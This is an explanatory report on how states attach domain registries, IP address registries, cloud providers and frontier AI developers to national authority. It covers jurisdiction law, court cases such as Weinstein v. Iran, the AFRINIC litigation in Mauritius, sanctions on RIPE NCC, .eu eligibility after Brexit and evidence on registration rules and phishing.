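# How states tie global digital infrastructure providers to national authority: domain registries, cloud services and frontier AI

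## Shared digital infrastructure and the ways a state can claim authority over it

Domain name registries keep the lists of names through which people find websites and send email. Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage over the internet. Both serve users in almost every country from offices and machines in only a few. A government whose citizens depend on such a service usually wants someone it can hold accountable for it. By law, it can require a head office, resident customers, a local agent or servers in the country. More recently, researchers and governments have proposed similar requirements for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and for customers who rent the computing power to train such models.

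Whether such a tie achieves anything depends on which organisation is technically able to act, and on which state may lawfully tell it to.

### A domain name, from root to registrant

The domain name system (DNS) translates readable names into the numeric addresses that machines use. One such name is icann.org, which belongs to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the system. *Evolution in the Management of Country Code Top-Level Domain Names (ccTLDs)* (Perset and Ypsilanti, 2006), a report for the OECD, describes the hierarchy in a name as running from right to left. The label after the last dot, such as .org or .fr, is the top-level domain. A computer looking for icann.org first contacts a root server, which holds a copy of the root, the list of all top-level domains. The root server directs the computer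 to the servers for .org, which direct it to the name servers for icann.org, and those return the numeric address.

An organisation is responsible for each step. At the top, ICANN performs a set of functions called IANA, which include assigning a manager to every top-level domain and recording the technical details in the root, according to IANA's *Root Zone Management*. The manager, called a registry, keeps the authoritative list of names under the top-level domain and sets the terms and prices. The registry for .org is the Public Interest Registry. Most registries leave the selling to registrars, companies that offer names to the public and enter them with the registry. The registrant is the person or organisation that holds the name. For icann.org in January 2012, the registrar was GoDaddy and the registrant was ICANN, at an address in Marina del Rey, California.

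*Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (Piscitello, 2012), written by an ICANN security technologist for lawyers and police seeking court orders to seize domain names, shows that the effect of an order depends heavily on who receives it. A registrar typically has the billing records and the customer's real identity, and it can transfer the name to someone else. The registry can lock the name and stop it from resolving, so that queries from anywhere in the world return a response that the domain does not exist. It can also redirect visitors to a police notice. A hosting company can remove the pages without affecting the name, while an internet service provider can block a site only for its own subscribers. An order at the root would affect far more names, since changing a top-level domain's manager there moves the whole domain and every name beneath it.

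An order to a registry therefore has effects well beyond the court's country. Piscitello noted that some orders covered names hosted outside the United States, in places where the conduct was legal. Suspending a name is also imprecise when criminals have broken into an honest company's website, because it harms the company and its visitors. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study of malicious registrations, leaves such cases to the hosting provider or the site's administrator.

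Contracts are another source of authority. Registrars that sell names under generic domains such as .com need accreditation from ICANN, and since April 2024 ICANN's contracts have required them and the generic registries to act against phishing, malware and similar abuse. Country-code domains, the two-letter ones such as .ca, have no such contract terms. They fall under national jurisdiction, where local law and the registry's own practice apply. Perset and Ypsilanti observed that many country-code registries rely on name servers outside the country, which can limit a government's control.

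### A cloud workload, from customer to chip

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US government's standard text, defines the cloud as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources. It lists "location independence" as a feature, meaning that customers generally do not control or know exactly where the machines are, though they may be able to choose a country or data centre. Data localisation rules turn this option into a duty by requiring companies to store or process data within a particular territory.

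How much a cloud provider controls depends on the product. The provider runs nearly everything in a finished application such as web-based email. Customers of infrastructure services install their own operating systems and programs on rented machines, while the provider controls the underlying hardware. An infrastructure provider can cut off a customer immediately, but it may know little about what the customer is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, argues that the provider could probably still tell that a customer was training a large AI model and measure the computing power used.

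Suppose an AI company wants to train a frontier model. It signs a contract with a cloud provider, which assigns the job to a data centre holding tens of thousands of specialised chips. With current technology the chips have to sit close together, so a large training run happens at one physical location, even if the service seems to the customer to have none. One firm, Nvidia, makes almost all the chips.

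A government could give orders to any party in this supply chain. It could order the customer to report the training run or stop it. It could require the provider to keep records, check who its customers are and refuse service, or require the data centre operator to admit inspectors or cut the power. The chip maker has the least control, because it can withhold future shipments but has little say over chips it has already delivered. Some AI companies own their data centres, which makes them both customer and provider and leaves no independent intermediary.

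Foreign companies often operate a country's data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value, which the paper uses as a proxy for computing power. The estimate is rough because the paper identifies no operator for projects that make up 36% of the value. Still, it is enough to show that a foreign government can have influence over the people who run a data centre on another country's soil.

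### Making rules, judging and enforcing

In international law, jurisdiction is a state's lawful power to act on people, property and events. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) divides it into three powers: the state's power to make rules, the power of its courts and agencies to judge whether someone has broken them, and the power of its officials to enforce the outcome by taking away property or liberty, using force if necessary.

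A state needs a connection to a person or activity to regulate it. The most common connection is territory, which lets a state regulate everything that happens within its borders. Nationality lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The effects doctrine lets it regulate conduct abroad that causes harm at home. The classic authority for this doctrine is the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to try a French officer whose ship had collided with a Turkish one on the high seas. States also claim authority over foreign acts that threaten their own governmental functions, crimes against their nationals, and a few universal crimes such as piracy.

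The *Lotus* collision did physical harm in one place, but online content, as Oxman points out, potentially affects every state, so the effects doctrine can give every state a claim over every publisher. In 2000 a French court ordered the US company Yahoo to take steps to prevent the sale of Nazi merchandise through its auction site, although the servers were in the United States and the service was aimed mainly at Americans. US courts tend to ask instead whether the foreign party targeted their territory. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, looks for a limit on jurisdiction in the requirement of a "genuine connection" between a state and what it regulates, but concedes that international law does not define the phrase and that states seldom invoke it. This limit is therefore weak, and states have wide freedom to make rules for foreign providers.

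Nationality is harder to apply to companies because states use different tests for it. Common-law countries tend to claim companies formed under their law, while many civil-law countries claim those with their seat on their territory. For some purposes, states also claim companies their nationals control. The United States does this in its sanctions rules, and other governments have protested.

Enforcement follows a much stricter rule. The *Lotus* judgment itself held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another's territory without permission. The difference makes sense because two countries can forbid the same fraud without getting in each other's way, since passing a law involves no action on the other's territory. If French officers made an arrest or seized servers in California, they would displace the authority that makes the United States a state. France may therefore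 lawfully make the rule and its courts may lawfully apply it, but if the company has nothing in France and ignores the judgment, the rule remains what Ryngaert calls "dead-letter".

The French government could then ask the United States for help, but it has no general right to receive it. States refuse to recognise foreign judgments in cases that they think had too little connection to the foreign state. Some have passed blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to cooperate with foreign enforcement, and laws that let a company recover what it paid under an excessive foreign judgment. Negotiators at The Hague began work in 1992 on a worldwide convention on jurisdiction and judgments, but the one they concluded in 2005 covers only cases where the parties had agreed on a court beforehand.

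If a provider must keep an office, an agent, money or machines in a country to do business there, officials can serve papers and collect fines locally, without asking another state for help. States with large markets have the most bargaining power, because providers will accept more demands to stay in them.

A state can also use the same link to exercise power abroad. A court can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over data that the company stores in another country, and the US CLOUD Act provides for such orders. The order has effects in that country even though no official travels there. Ryngaert considers it unsettled whether international law permits this, because a growing number of mostly Western states do it but the practice is far from universal.

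### What an attachment is

An attachment is a legal link that makes a provider, or its user, answerable to a particular state. Specifying an attachment means identifying who is attached, to which state, by which connecting factor (the fact on which the link rests), and what happens if the link is missing.

Some country-code registries accept only registrants who reside or are established in the domain's country, and refuse the name to anyone else. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would tie cloud providers to the Union through European ownership and the location of infrastructure, with four tiers of requirements that grow stricter as the work becomes more sensitive. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, a provider that falls short would lose the sensitive work. The consequence of non-compliance deserves the most scrutiny in any such rule, because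 a provider with no other presence in the country can ignore a duty that isn't enforced.

The main connecting factors are these:

- **Seat:** the company was formed under the state's law or has its head office there.
- **Residence:** the person lives there, or the organisation has an establishment or address there.
- **Citizenship:** the person holds the state's nationality, wherever they live.
- **Local representative:** somebody in the territory accepts orders for a provider based outside it.
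- **Location of data:** the provider stores or processes the data on the state's territory.
- **Ownership:** the people or companies that control the provider belong to the state.
- **Headquarters of the customer:** the company that uses the service has its head office in the state.

Three related ideas are easy to confuse with attachment. Data protection law governs what a company may do with personal information. It may include an attachment, such as a duty to name a representative, but the attachment only determines whom the regulator can hold to the law's duties. In content blocking, a government orders domestic networks to stop carrying a site, without making the foreign provider answerable to anyone. Blocking is often the penalty for lacking an attachment. Lawyers also use "attachment" to mean seizing a debtor's property to satisfy a claim, as creditors of Iran tried to do when they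 asked US courts for the country's .ir domain.

### One company and four states

A hypothetical cloud company is incorporated in state A and owned by a parent company in B. Its servers are in C, and it has a customer in D but no office, staff or money there.

| State | Ground for making rules | What the state can enforce at home |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nationality: the company exists under A's law | Orders against the company's officers and assets in A, and against its corporate registration |
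| B | Nationality of the parent; control of the subsidiary, which other states may dispute | Orders and fines against the parent |
| C | Territory: the machines and the people who tend them | Inspection, seizure or disconnection of the servers |
| D | Territory and nationality for the customer; effects for the company | A ban on the customer's use of the service, and blocking by domestic networks |

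All four claims can hold at the same time, and international law does not formally rank them. If B orders the parent to obtain a file and C forbids its export, the company will break one state's law whatever it does. Some lawyers would give C priority because the act happens there. In practice the company will probably decide based on which state can do it more harm.

B's position is stronger than its disputed claim over the subsidiary suggests, because B can put pressure on the parent company. The same arrangement exists between France and the United States. In June 2025, the legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, according to an account that the House of Lords Library quotes.

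D is in the weakest position, and its options would give it different kinds of power. Requiring the provider to appoint a local representative gives D somebody to serve with an order, though perhaps no assets to seize. Requiring it to open a local establishment is likely to bring staff and money within reach as well. Requiring local storage gives D the power over the machines that C had, but B keeps its power over the parent company. Only a rule on ownership would weaken B's power, and few providers may then qualify.

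## Where the registry itself is based

The place where the operator is based is the oldest connecting factor in the domain name system. In 1994 Jon Postel, who then ran IANA, wrote RFC 1591, a memo on how top-level domains should be assigned. It required at least the administrative contact for a country-code domain to live in the country concerned. IANA's *Common Questions on delegating and transferring country-code top-level domains (ccTLDs)* now requires both the manager and the administrative contact to be resident there, which makes them "accountable to the local community and subject to local law".

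### Residence for country codes, contracts for the rest

IANA applies this rule when someone asks to take on a domain or transfer it to a new manager. The rule covers the organisation that sets policy for the domain, but that organisation may hire a foreign company to run the technical side. If a territory belongs to a larger state, its manager may be based elsewhere in that state, provided the local internet community agrees and the same law still applies.

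IANA expects anyone applying to manage a country-code domain to consult the country's government, but does not require the government's consent. If a ministry never replies, the applicant need only show reasonable attempts to reach it. The applicant must also show support from the local internet community, for whom the manager is supposed to act as a trustee.

In practice the residence requirement gives governments much of the power that the procedure does not, because it makes the registry subject to their laws and courts. Governments use this power to set conditions on who may hold a domain name, for example, and the EU uses it to supervise registries.

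Generic domains have no such rule. ICANN picks the registry and binds it by contract, and the registry may be based anywhere. The registry for .com, by far the largest generic domain, is Verisign, a US company that also maintains the root file. In *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit explained that ICANN recommended changes to the root, the US Department of Commerce authorised them and Verisign carried them out. The department gave up its role in October 2016, but ICANN and Verisign remained American companies, so they are still subject to American courts and sanctions law.

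### What a US seat means for foreigners

The seizure of bodog.com shows how far a US court's power over Verisign extends. The name belonged to an online gambling business founded by a Canadian, Calvin Ayre, and its registrar was also Canadian. In February 2012 federal authorities in Maryland, who accused the business of taking illegal sports bets from Americans, obtained a warrant for the name. Verisign redirected it at the registry, so the authorities did not need the registrar's help, and visitors from every country saw a US government notice. The United States was able to take the name because the .com registry is based there. A holder who wants to avoid this can choose a domain whose registry is based in another country, but will then depend on that country's courts.

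Sanctions apply without a court case. As a US corporation, ICANN needs a licence from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) for dealings that US sanctions would otherwise forbid. OFAC can also grant a general exemption for a class of dealings. ICANN had not applied for one by December 2021, although groups in its community had asked it to for years, according to *How to protect the neutrality of address stewards in Europe* (2021) by CENTR, the association of European country-code registries. At the start of November 2026, the government of the Netherlands, a US ally, warned that American control over key parts of the internet leaves European organisations exposed to US sanctions, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch government warns US sanctions could hit European internet services* (2026).

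### Weinstein v. Iran

Creditors have tried to use ICANN's seat in the United States to take whole countries' domains. Victims of terrorist attacks and their families held seven US judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea, together worth about $1.8 billion, and had been unable to collect. In June 2014 they served writs on ICANN to seize the domains .ir, .sy and .kp, along with the numeric IP addresses that supported them. They planned to have ICANN reassign the domains, then sell or license the right to run them. That right has a market value because a manager can charge for every name. Tuvalu, for example, had leased out the management of .tv for millions of dollars.

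The trial court threw out the writs that November. It held that local law lets creditors seize only "goods, chattels, and credits", and that a country-code domain is none of these because it exists only through the services of the people who run it. In August 2016 the appeals court reached the same result on different grounds, without deciding whether a domain is property.

The argument ran as follows:

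1. US law protects a foreign state's property from seizure unless an exception applies. ICANN contended that this immunity left the court without power to hear the case. The court disagreed: immunity is a presumption that creditors have to overcome, and the court may hear them try.
2. The creditors had failed to argue most of the exceptions properly. This ended the claims under three of the seven judgments, and the claim to the IP addresses altogether. The other four judgments survived under an exception for states that sponsor terrorism.
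3. The court then assumed, without deciding, that local law was no obstacle, that the domains were property, and that the three states had some interest in them that creditors could seize.
4. Even on those assumptions, the terrorism exception lets a court protect people who have no liability for the judgment. The court found "enormous third-party interests at stake" and no way to satisfy the creditors without harming them.

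Changing the entry for .ir in the root would not have moved the list of names under it, which is on servers abroad. According to ICANN, the Iranian manager would not hand over the registrants' records. A US court could not compel it to. If ICANN had pointed .ir at the creditors' servers, those servers would have had no record of the existing names, and most users would have lost access to the sites. A forced transfer would also have bypassed ICANN's checks on whether a new manager is competent and committed to the local community.

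The D.C. Circuit also feared a larger harm, that one name could lead to different sites in different countries. ICANN's authority depends on network operators around the world choosing to use its root. Iran could have ordered its internet providers to keep using the old servers, and other states might have done the same. This harm is more speculative, since the judgment itself cites the view that operators would abandon an established root only if something had gone seriously wrong. But the first harm was close to certain, and seems enough to support the result.

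The decision left open whether a country-code domain is property under US law and who would own it. ICANN cited internet standards that call talk of ownership inappropriate, in line with RFC 1591, but the court did not adopt that view. It also did not rule on IP addresses, and it gave ICANN no immunity. Because the outcome depended on harm to others, a domain with few users and a manager willing to hand over its records would make a harder case. The reasoning also offers little protection to the holder of a single .com name, because Verisign has the records for .com and can redirect one name without disturbing the rest.

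### RIPE NCC and European sanctions

Five regional registries allocate blocks of IP addresses to networks and record who holds them. They coordinate through the Number Resource Organization (NRO). The registry for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia is RIPE NCC, an association under Dutch law with its headquarters in Amsterdam. In 2023 it had more than 20,000 members in 75 countries, many of them outside the EU, and all its members depend on how the Netherlands interprets EU sanctions.

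That reading has changed several times. RIPE NCC (2023) told the Dutch government in a consultation that the authorities had agreed in 2012 that sanctions against whole countries did not affect address registration, though financial restrictions on listed persons did apply. In 2020 the foreign ministry classed addresses as "economic resources", which RIPE NCC must freeze when a listed person holds them. RIPE NCC disagreed but had to comply, since violations carry fines and up to five years in prison.

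In June 2022 the EU exempted resources strictly necessary for electronic communications from its financial restrictions on Russia, and in April 2023 the Dutch authorities confirmed that the exemption covered IP addresses. RIPE NCC lifted restrictions on 49 holders, as its chief legal officer, Fragkouli, explained in *A Note on Our Latest Sanctions Transparency Report*. The exemption did not cover every holder, and it did not help those in Iran and Syria.

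A freeze applies to the registration, so the holder cannot obtain more addresses or transfer existing ones, but its network keeps working. In September 2026 RIPE NCC froze the registrations of 28 Russian holders, raising the number of confirmed cases from 25 to 53, according to Domain Brief's German trade newsletter article *Das RIPE NCC friert erstmals Adressen vieler russischer Inhaber ein*. The registry's report gave no reason for the increase. Together, the 28 hold only 14,592 of the older IPv4 addresses. RIPE NCC also restricts two Iranian members that hold about 4.37 million, because they have not cooperated with its checks or cannot supply the documents. Nobody has confirmed that either is under sanctions.

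Screening has some effect on many more holders. RIPE NCC (2026) reported that automatic screening had produced 2,172 possible matches with EU and US sanctions lists by July 2026. Most turn out to be false, but a holder cannot obtain or transfer addresses until staff have cleared the match.

RIPE NCC has no duty to follow US sanctions, but Dutch banks with American operations worry about them and refuse payments from some countries. In 2021 the registry could not invoice 67 members for this reason, and it was preparing to use banks in Dubai. A registry can therefore be subject to a second state through its bank, in addition to the state where it is based.

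The host government also has discretion in applying sanctions. From September 2022 the European Commission repeatedly asked the Netherlands whether sanctions required blocking internet providers in Russian-occupied Ukraine. More than a year after the invasion, the Dutch decided that the sanctions did not require this, according to NL Times' *Netherlands ignored EU sanctions to block Russian internet traffic*.

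### AFRINIC in the Mauritian courts

The African registry, AFRINIC, has had far more trouble with its seat, mostly from a private company. AFRINIC is a non-profit company under Mauritian law. From 2013 it allocated 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by Lu Heng, a Hong Kong resident. IPv4 addresses have since become scarce and valuable. In 2021 AFRINIC alleged breaches of contract and moved to take the addresses back. CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa's 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses* reports that the North American registry found the overwhelming majority of them in use outside Africa, and that this finding is disputed.

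Cloud Innovation sued AFRINIC in Mauritius. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 91 numbered proceedings up to April 2026, about half of them brought by Cloud Innovation. Many failed or were withdrawn, but temporary orders still did serious damage. In July 2021 a judge froze AFRINIC's bank accounts after hearing only Cloud Innovation's side, and the court didn't lift the order for nearly three months. The NRO complained to the Mauritian government that a later order had stopped the annual election of directors.

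In September 2023 the Supreme Court put AFRINIC under an official receiver, whose main task was to hold elections and restore a board. AFRINIC's appeal failed in October 2024. A second receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, took over in February 2025 and held an election that June. He annulled it after complaints of fraud and objections from ICANN, the Mauritian government and others, as ISPA (2025), the South African association of internet providers, told its members. In July Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC.

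The government then made AFRINIC a "declared company" under the Companies Act. In the notice, reproduced in *AfriNIC news*, it called the process behind the receivership "legally questionable". Within weeks, Cloud Innovation had won an interim order against the inspection that followed the declaration.

AFRINIC has since partly recovered. It has a board again, and in November 2026 it held a policy meeting in Cape Town, as ITWeb's *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* reported. But the receivership continues, and the petition to dissolve the registry is undecided. According to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, an unnamed Mauritian judge expects the case back in court in February 2027, though no published order sets a date.

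ICANN has been a party to that case since May 2026. It argues that IP addresses are not AFRINIC's assets, so a liquidator could not distribute them. The Dutch ministry's view does not settle this, because an address can be an economic resource for its holder without belonging to the registry. If the Mauritian court reaches the point, it will have to decide much the same question about addresses that the American judges avoided about domains.

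Another dispute concerns who controls AFRINIC. On 9 October 2026 an entry in the Mauritian companies register listed Cloud Innovation as a member of AFRINIC. That status can carry the right to vote and appoint directors, so the entry could help decide who governs Africa's address registry. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025. AFRINIC points to an oral ruling eight days later that described Cloud Innovation as "simply a resource member", meaning a holder of addresses without those rights. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reported that the receiver has demanded the entry's removal. *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member* (Williams, 2026) reported that Cloud Innovation was still contesting that demand in early December.

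### Immunity, a treaty or a move

The most modest remedy is an exemption from sanctions. RIPE NCC wants the EU to exempt all internet numbers, and critics of ICANN want ICANN to seek a general licence from OFAC. An exemption leaves the courts' powers intact, so it reduces accountability only slightly. The Russian case suggests that an exemption works, but only for what its wording covers. It would not have helped AFRINIC, because AFRINIC faced lawsuits.

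The other four regional registries proposed something closer to immunity for AFRINIC. In their 2022 letter, they asked Mauritius to recognise it as an international organisation, and added that it would remain accountable to Mauritian law and the courts. It is hard to see how both could hold, because the registries were complaining about court orders. A status that left the courts' powers alone would not have prevented those orders, while removing those powers would also have removed the members' main protection against a badly run registry. A RIPE NCC member made a similar objection on a mailing list, in *NRO letter to Mauritian Government*, asking why AFRINIC, its representatives and possibly their families should receive "something that effectively resembles an immunity".

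The objection is a strong one, because AFRINIC has needed outside control. Head Topics' *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role* attributes part of its troubles to internal corruption, and a court-appointed receiver annulled the tainted election. RIPE NCC, one of the letter's signatories, later told the Dutch government that a host state's courts are "an essential means of ensuring accountability". A narrower protection might be defensible, such as a rule that judges must hear the registry before freezing its operating funds. Full immunity would require a substitute for the courts, such as binding arbitration open to members, but the letter did not include one.

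A treaty seat would place a registry under an agreement between states, as with the International Telecommunication Union in Geneva, so the host state could not change the terms alone. But governments would collectively gain the control that IANA's procedure denies them individually, and states that sanction one another would have to agree on the treaty. Members and registrants might find a council of governments harder to challenge than a national court.

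Relocating the registry would be simpler, but it would then depend on a new host state. The African internet community chose Mauritius for its stable legal system, according to the registries' letter, and RIPE NCC is still affected by sanctions despite being based in a country with strong courts. A move can also benefit a litigant. Cloud Innovation presents dissolving AFRINIC as a way to transfer its functions to a successor under court supervision, and the company would have an obvious interest in who that successor was. ICANN warned in 2025 that it might review whether AFRINIC still met its obligations, but there was no settled procedure for withdrawing recognition from a regional registry. Domain Brief reported in September 2026 that one was being prepared.

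## Residence and citizenship conditions for holders of domain names

The state where a registry is based has power over every name in the domain, wherever the holders live. Many country-code registries also require holders to have a connection with the country. This requirement can reserve the domain for people who belong to the country, and it can give the state someone to hold responsible for a site. A connection that serves the first aim may not serve the second. For instance, a German living in London is an EU citizen, but an EU court may struggle to collect a fine from them.

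### What counts as a connection

The American domain, .us, has a broad test called nexus. Registry Services, a GoDaddy company, runs the domain under a contract with the US government. Registry Services' *usTLD Nexus Requirements Policy* (2021) sets out three categories of eligible holder:

1. People who are US citizens or permanent residents, or whose main home is in the United States.
2. Organisations formed under US law.
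3. Foreign organisations with a "bona fide presence" in the country.

An American living in Paris qualifies for a name by citizenship, and a French national living in Boston qualifies by residence. A foreign organisation can show presence in the United States through an office or regular lawful activity, such as selling to American customers, as long as it doesn't do this mainly to qualify. Every holder must also certify that the domain's name servers are in the United States.

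In Canada, CIRA's *General Registration Rules* (2023) require every applicant for a .ca name to meet the registry's Canadian Presence Requirements. Applicants can qualify under eighteen categories, including citizens, permanent residents, Aboriginal peoples, corporations, partnerships and hospitals. Another category covers owners of trademarks registered in Canada, so a company can qualify without an office in the country. Public bodies can qualify through official marks such as crests and emblems, but only for names that contain the exact words of the mark. CIRA also treats people who registered .ca names before 8 November 2000, when a university ran the domain, as meeting the requirements for those names.

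The .eu domain is open to residents of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and to organisations established there. Citizens of these countries can hold a .eu name wherever they live, but a company established elsewhere doesn't qualify through its owner's citizenship. For example, a German who owns a London company can register a .eu name personally but not in the company's name.

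China's .cn registry requires proof of identity, which is a separate condition from residence or citizenship. The generic domain .com has no eligibility conditions. ICANN's contract with registrars requires them to collect accurate contact details and verify them within 15 days of registration.

| Domain | Connection required | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| .us | Citizenship, residence, formation under US law, or a foreign organisation's office or regular activity | Self-certification, then spot checks |
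| .ca | One of eighteen categories, including citizenship, permanent residence, a Canadian corporation or a Canadian trademark | Possible audit after registration |
| .eu | Residence or establishment in the European Economic Area, or citizenship for individuals | Declared address or citizenship, with proof in some cases |
| .cn | None shown by an identity check alone | Identity documents |
| .com | None | Verification of contact details after registration |

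Some other registries settle for a local contact or address, which may belong to somebody other than the holder.

These connections give the state different amounts of power. Residence or an establishment usually puts the holder, or at least some of the holder's property, within reach of local courts. Citizenship or formation under local law may not, because a citizen can live abroad and a company can keep its staff and money there. If the holder's only connection is a trademark, the state may be able to act only against the mark.

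### How registries check

To register a .us name, the applicant picks a nexus category on a form and certifies that it applies. *US domain policies*, from the wholesale platform OpenSRS, tells resellers that they don't need to supply further proof. In September 2023, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that GoDaddy was selling .us names for $4.99 and that its own order form came with the answer "I am a citizen of the US" already filled in.

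Interisle, a consulting firm, found 30,000 .us phishing names in a year of data, KrebsOnSecurity reported. At least 109 of them targeted the US Postal Service and its customers. Interisle took the numbers as a sign of a possible problem with how the nexus rule, which requires holders to have a connection to the United States, was administered. The numbers don't prove that the holders were ineligible, because Americans also commit fraud and foreign criminals can use stolen American identities. They show that having the rule hadn't kept phishing out of the domain.

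Registry Services makes spot checks after registration, and its *usTLD Nexus Dispute Policy and Rules* (2021) lets outsiders challenge a holder. Registry Services' *Evidence Accepted for usTLD Nexus Checks* (2021) lists what a holder can send in reply. A citizen can send a passport or birth certificate, a permanent resident a green card, and a US organisation a recent lease or tax document. A foreign organisation can send a bill of sale to an American buyer. The policy requires regular activity, but a single sale seems to be enough to pass, so a foreign holder may have no assets in the United States for a court to seize.

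The checks do find ineligible names. Registry Services' *usTLD WHOIS Accuracy Annual Report 2025* (2026) found that 1,136 of 23,955 randomly sampled names, about one in twenty, failed in 2025. The registry deleted those and another 34,672 names with the same registration details, about 30 for each failure, which suggests that a fairly small number of holders had registered names in bulk. Some of the 1,136 names may have belonged to eligible people who missed the registry's email, since a holder who doesn't complete the check loses the name.

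In February 2026 the registry reviewed 30,448 names, more than in the whole 2025 sample, and 99.8% passed the first stage, according to Registry Services' *Registry Operator Monthly Report* (2026). This pass rate is limited evidence that registrants are eligible, because staff at that stage judge eligibility from the registration record, and a false but plausible American address would pass.

Registrars do little to catch false addresses before registration. For a study of malicious registrations, Nosyk and colleagues tried to open accounts with registrars using faulty contact details. Of 31 registrars, 26 sent a message to confirm the email address, only six checked that the phone number worked, and seven objected to a postal code missing two digits. The study also cites earlier research on .eu, in which attackers in three campaigns had entered combinations of street address and country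 that did not exist.

Canada's registry can also audit holders later and cancel a name if the holder no longer qualifies. The registrar dotCanada says on its blog that these audits are rare for individuals and tend to involve disputed or valuable names.

### Britain's loss of .eu

Brexit was close to a natural experiment, because British holders lost their eligibility for .eu domains without moving or changing their sites. Murphy (2022), in *Over 6,000 Brexit domains snapped up after mass delete* and the earlier reports collected with it, followed the figures published by EURid, the Belgian organisation that runs .eu.

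| Date | .eu names registered in the UK |
|---|---:|
| End of June 2016 | 294,436 |
| End of 2019 | 150,024 |
| End of September 2020 | 130,114 |
| End of 2020 | about 77,000 |
| End of March 2021 | 59,779 |
| End of June 2021 | 46,523 |
| End of September 2021 | 3,714 |

The UK left the EU in January 2020, but a transition period kept most of the old rules in place until the end of that year. On 1 January 2021 EURid suspended about 80,000 names and notified some 48,000 holders. Websites and email addresses that used those names stopped working. The holders had until the end of March to show that they qualified, a deadline EURid later extended to the end of June. On 1 July it withdrew the names that were still suspended.

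Even then, an eligible holder could recover a name by applying before the end of the year. EURid's *Update on Brexit-related domain names in the “WITHDRAWN” status* (2021) explained that the registry would reactivate the name, add a year to its term and give the holder a code for moving it to a registrar. On 3 January 2022 EURid released about 48,000 names to the public, and buyers registered around 6,000 of them on the first day. The number released is close to the number of holders notified a year earlier, apparently by coincidence.

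For many individuals, keeping a .eu name depended on citizenship. A Polish citizen living in Leeds could keep one by declaring that citizenship, while a British neighbour had to give theirs up or transfer it to somebody eligible. British citizens legally resident in the EU could also keep their names. By the end of September 2021, 16,676 names depended on the holder's citizenship. People in the UK held at most 3,714 of these, so most belonged to EU citizens living elsewhere outside the EU.

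The figures don't support one of Murphy's headlines, which attributes the loss of almost 300,000 British registrations to Brexit. About half the fall came before the end of 2019, while British holders were still eligible. Some of them were probably preparing for Brexit, and others must have let names lapse for unrelated reasons. Without a comparison group, the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to Brexit.

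Holders also kept many names in use by changing the registered address. Murphy estimated that they moved about 50,000 names this way in the last months of 2020. In the first quarter of 2021 the number of .eu names in Ireland grew by 9.4%, to 85,381, and Murphy wondered whether British holders had contributed to the growth. If a firm in Manchester transfers its name to a subsidiary in Dublin, the UK total falls by one, but the site and the people who run it may stay the same.

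The 48,000 names released in 2022 are a better measure of outright loss. They were 16% of the 2016 total and 60% of the names suspended. The loss was probably larger, because some holders would have let their names expire earlier. The drop from 46,523 names to 3,714 in the third quarter of 2021 is the clearest effect of the rule itself, because it followed the withdrawal on 1 July. Most of those names, however, had already been out of service for six months.

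The condition was effective as a membership rule, but it is less clear what it did for accountability. EURid could suspend a British holder's name before Brexit and could have continued to do so afterwards, because its power came from running the registry. The holders who lost their names had not been accused of misconduct.

### Does eligibility reduce phishing?

Another argument for strict conditions is that they deter criminals. The largest recent test of this is INFERMAL, an ICANN-funded study by Nosyk and colleagues. The researchers collected 534,000 web addresses that three phishing blocklists had reported between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude legitimate sites that criminals had hacked, they kept only names registered within 90 days before the report and taken down within a month after it. After matching these with data on registrars' prices and services, they had 14,474 malicious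 names across 31 registrars and 165 top-level domains.

They recorded 73 features of the registrars and top-level domains, including prices, payment methods, identity checks and eligibility restrictions. Because registrars and registries each set some of these, they analysed each combination of registrar and top-level domain separately, such as .com names sold by GoDaddy. They then used a regression to estimate how the number of malicious names in each combination varied with fourteen variables built from the features.

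The regression models the logarithm of the expected number of malicious names. The coefficient for restrictions was −1.0053, and e^−1.0053 is about 0.37, so pairs with restrictions had about 63% fewer malicious names than otherwise similar pairs without them. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 44% to 76% fewer.

This figure can't show the effect of a residence rule alone. The researchers recorded fourteen kinds of restriction, including local presence, proof of identity, membership of a profession, age limits, limits on content and sale through a single registrar. They merged all fourteen into one variable before running the regression, to avoid problems with overlapping measures. The result would look the same if identity checks caused the whole effect and local presence had none.

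The regression also counts malicious names without adjusting for the total number of names in each pair. Restricted domains may attract fewer registrations of every kind, which would produce fewer malicious names even if the restrictions deterred criminals no more than other registrants.

The study's second model partly answers this by comparing the malicious names with about 15,400 benign ones. Restrictions were associated with 19% lower odds that a name was malicious. For a name that otherwise had an even chance of being malicious, that would lower the probability to about 45%. So criminals do seem to avoid restricted domains more than honest buyers do, but the difference is much smaller than one might infer from the 63% figure. The second model uses the same merged variable, so it doesn't isolate local presence either.

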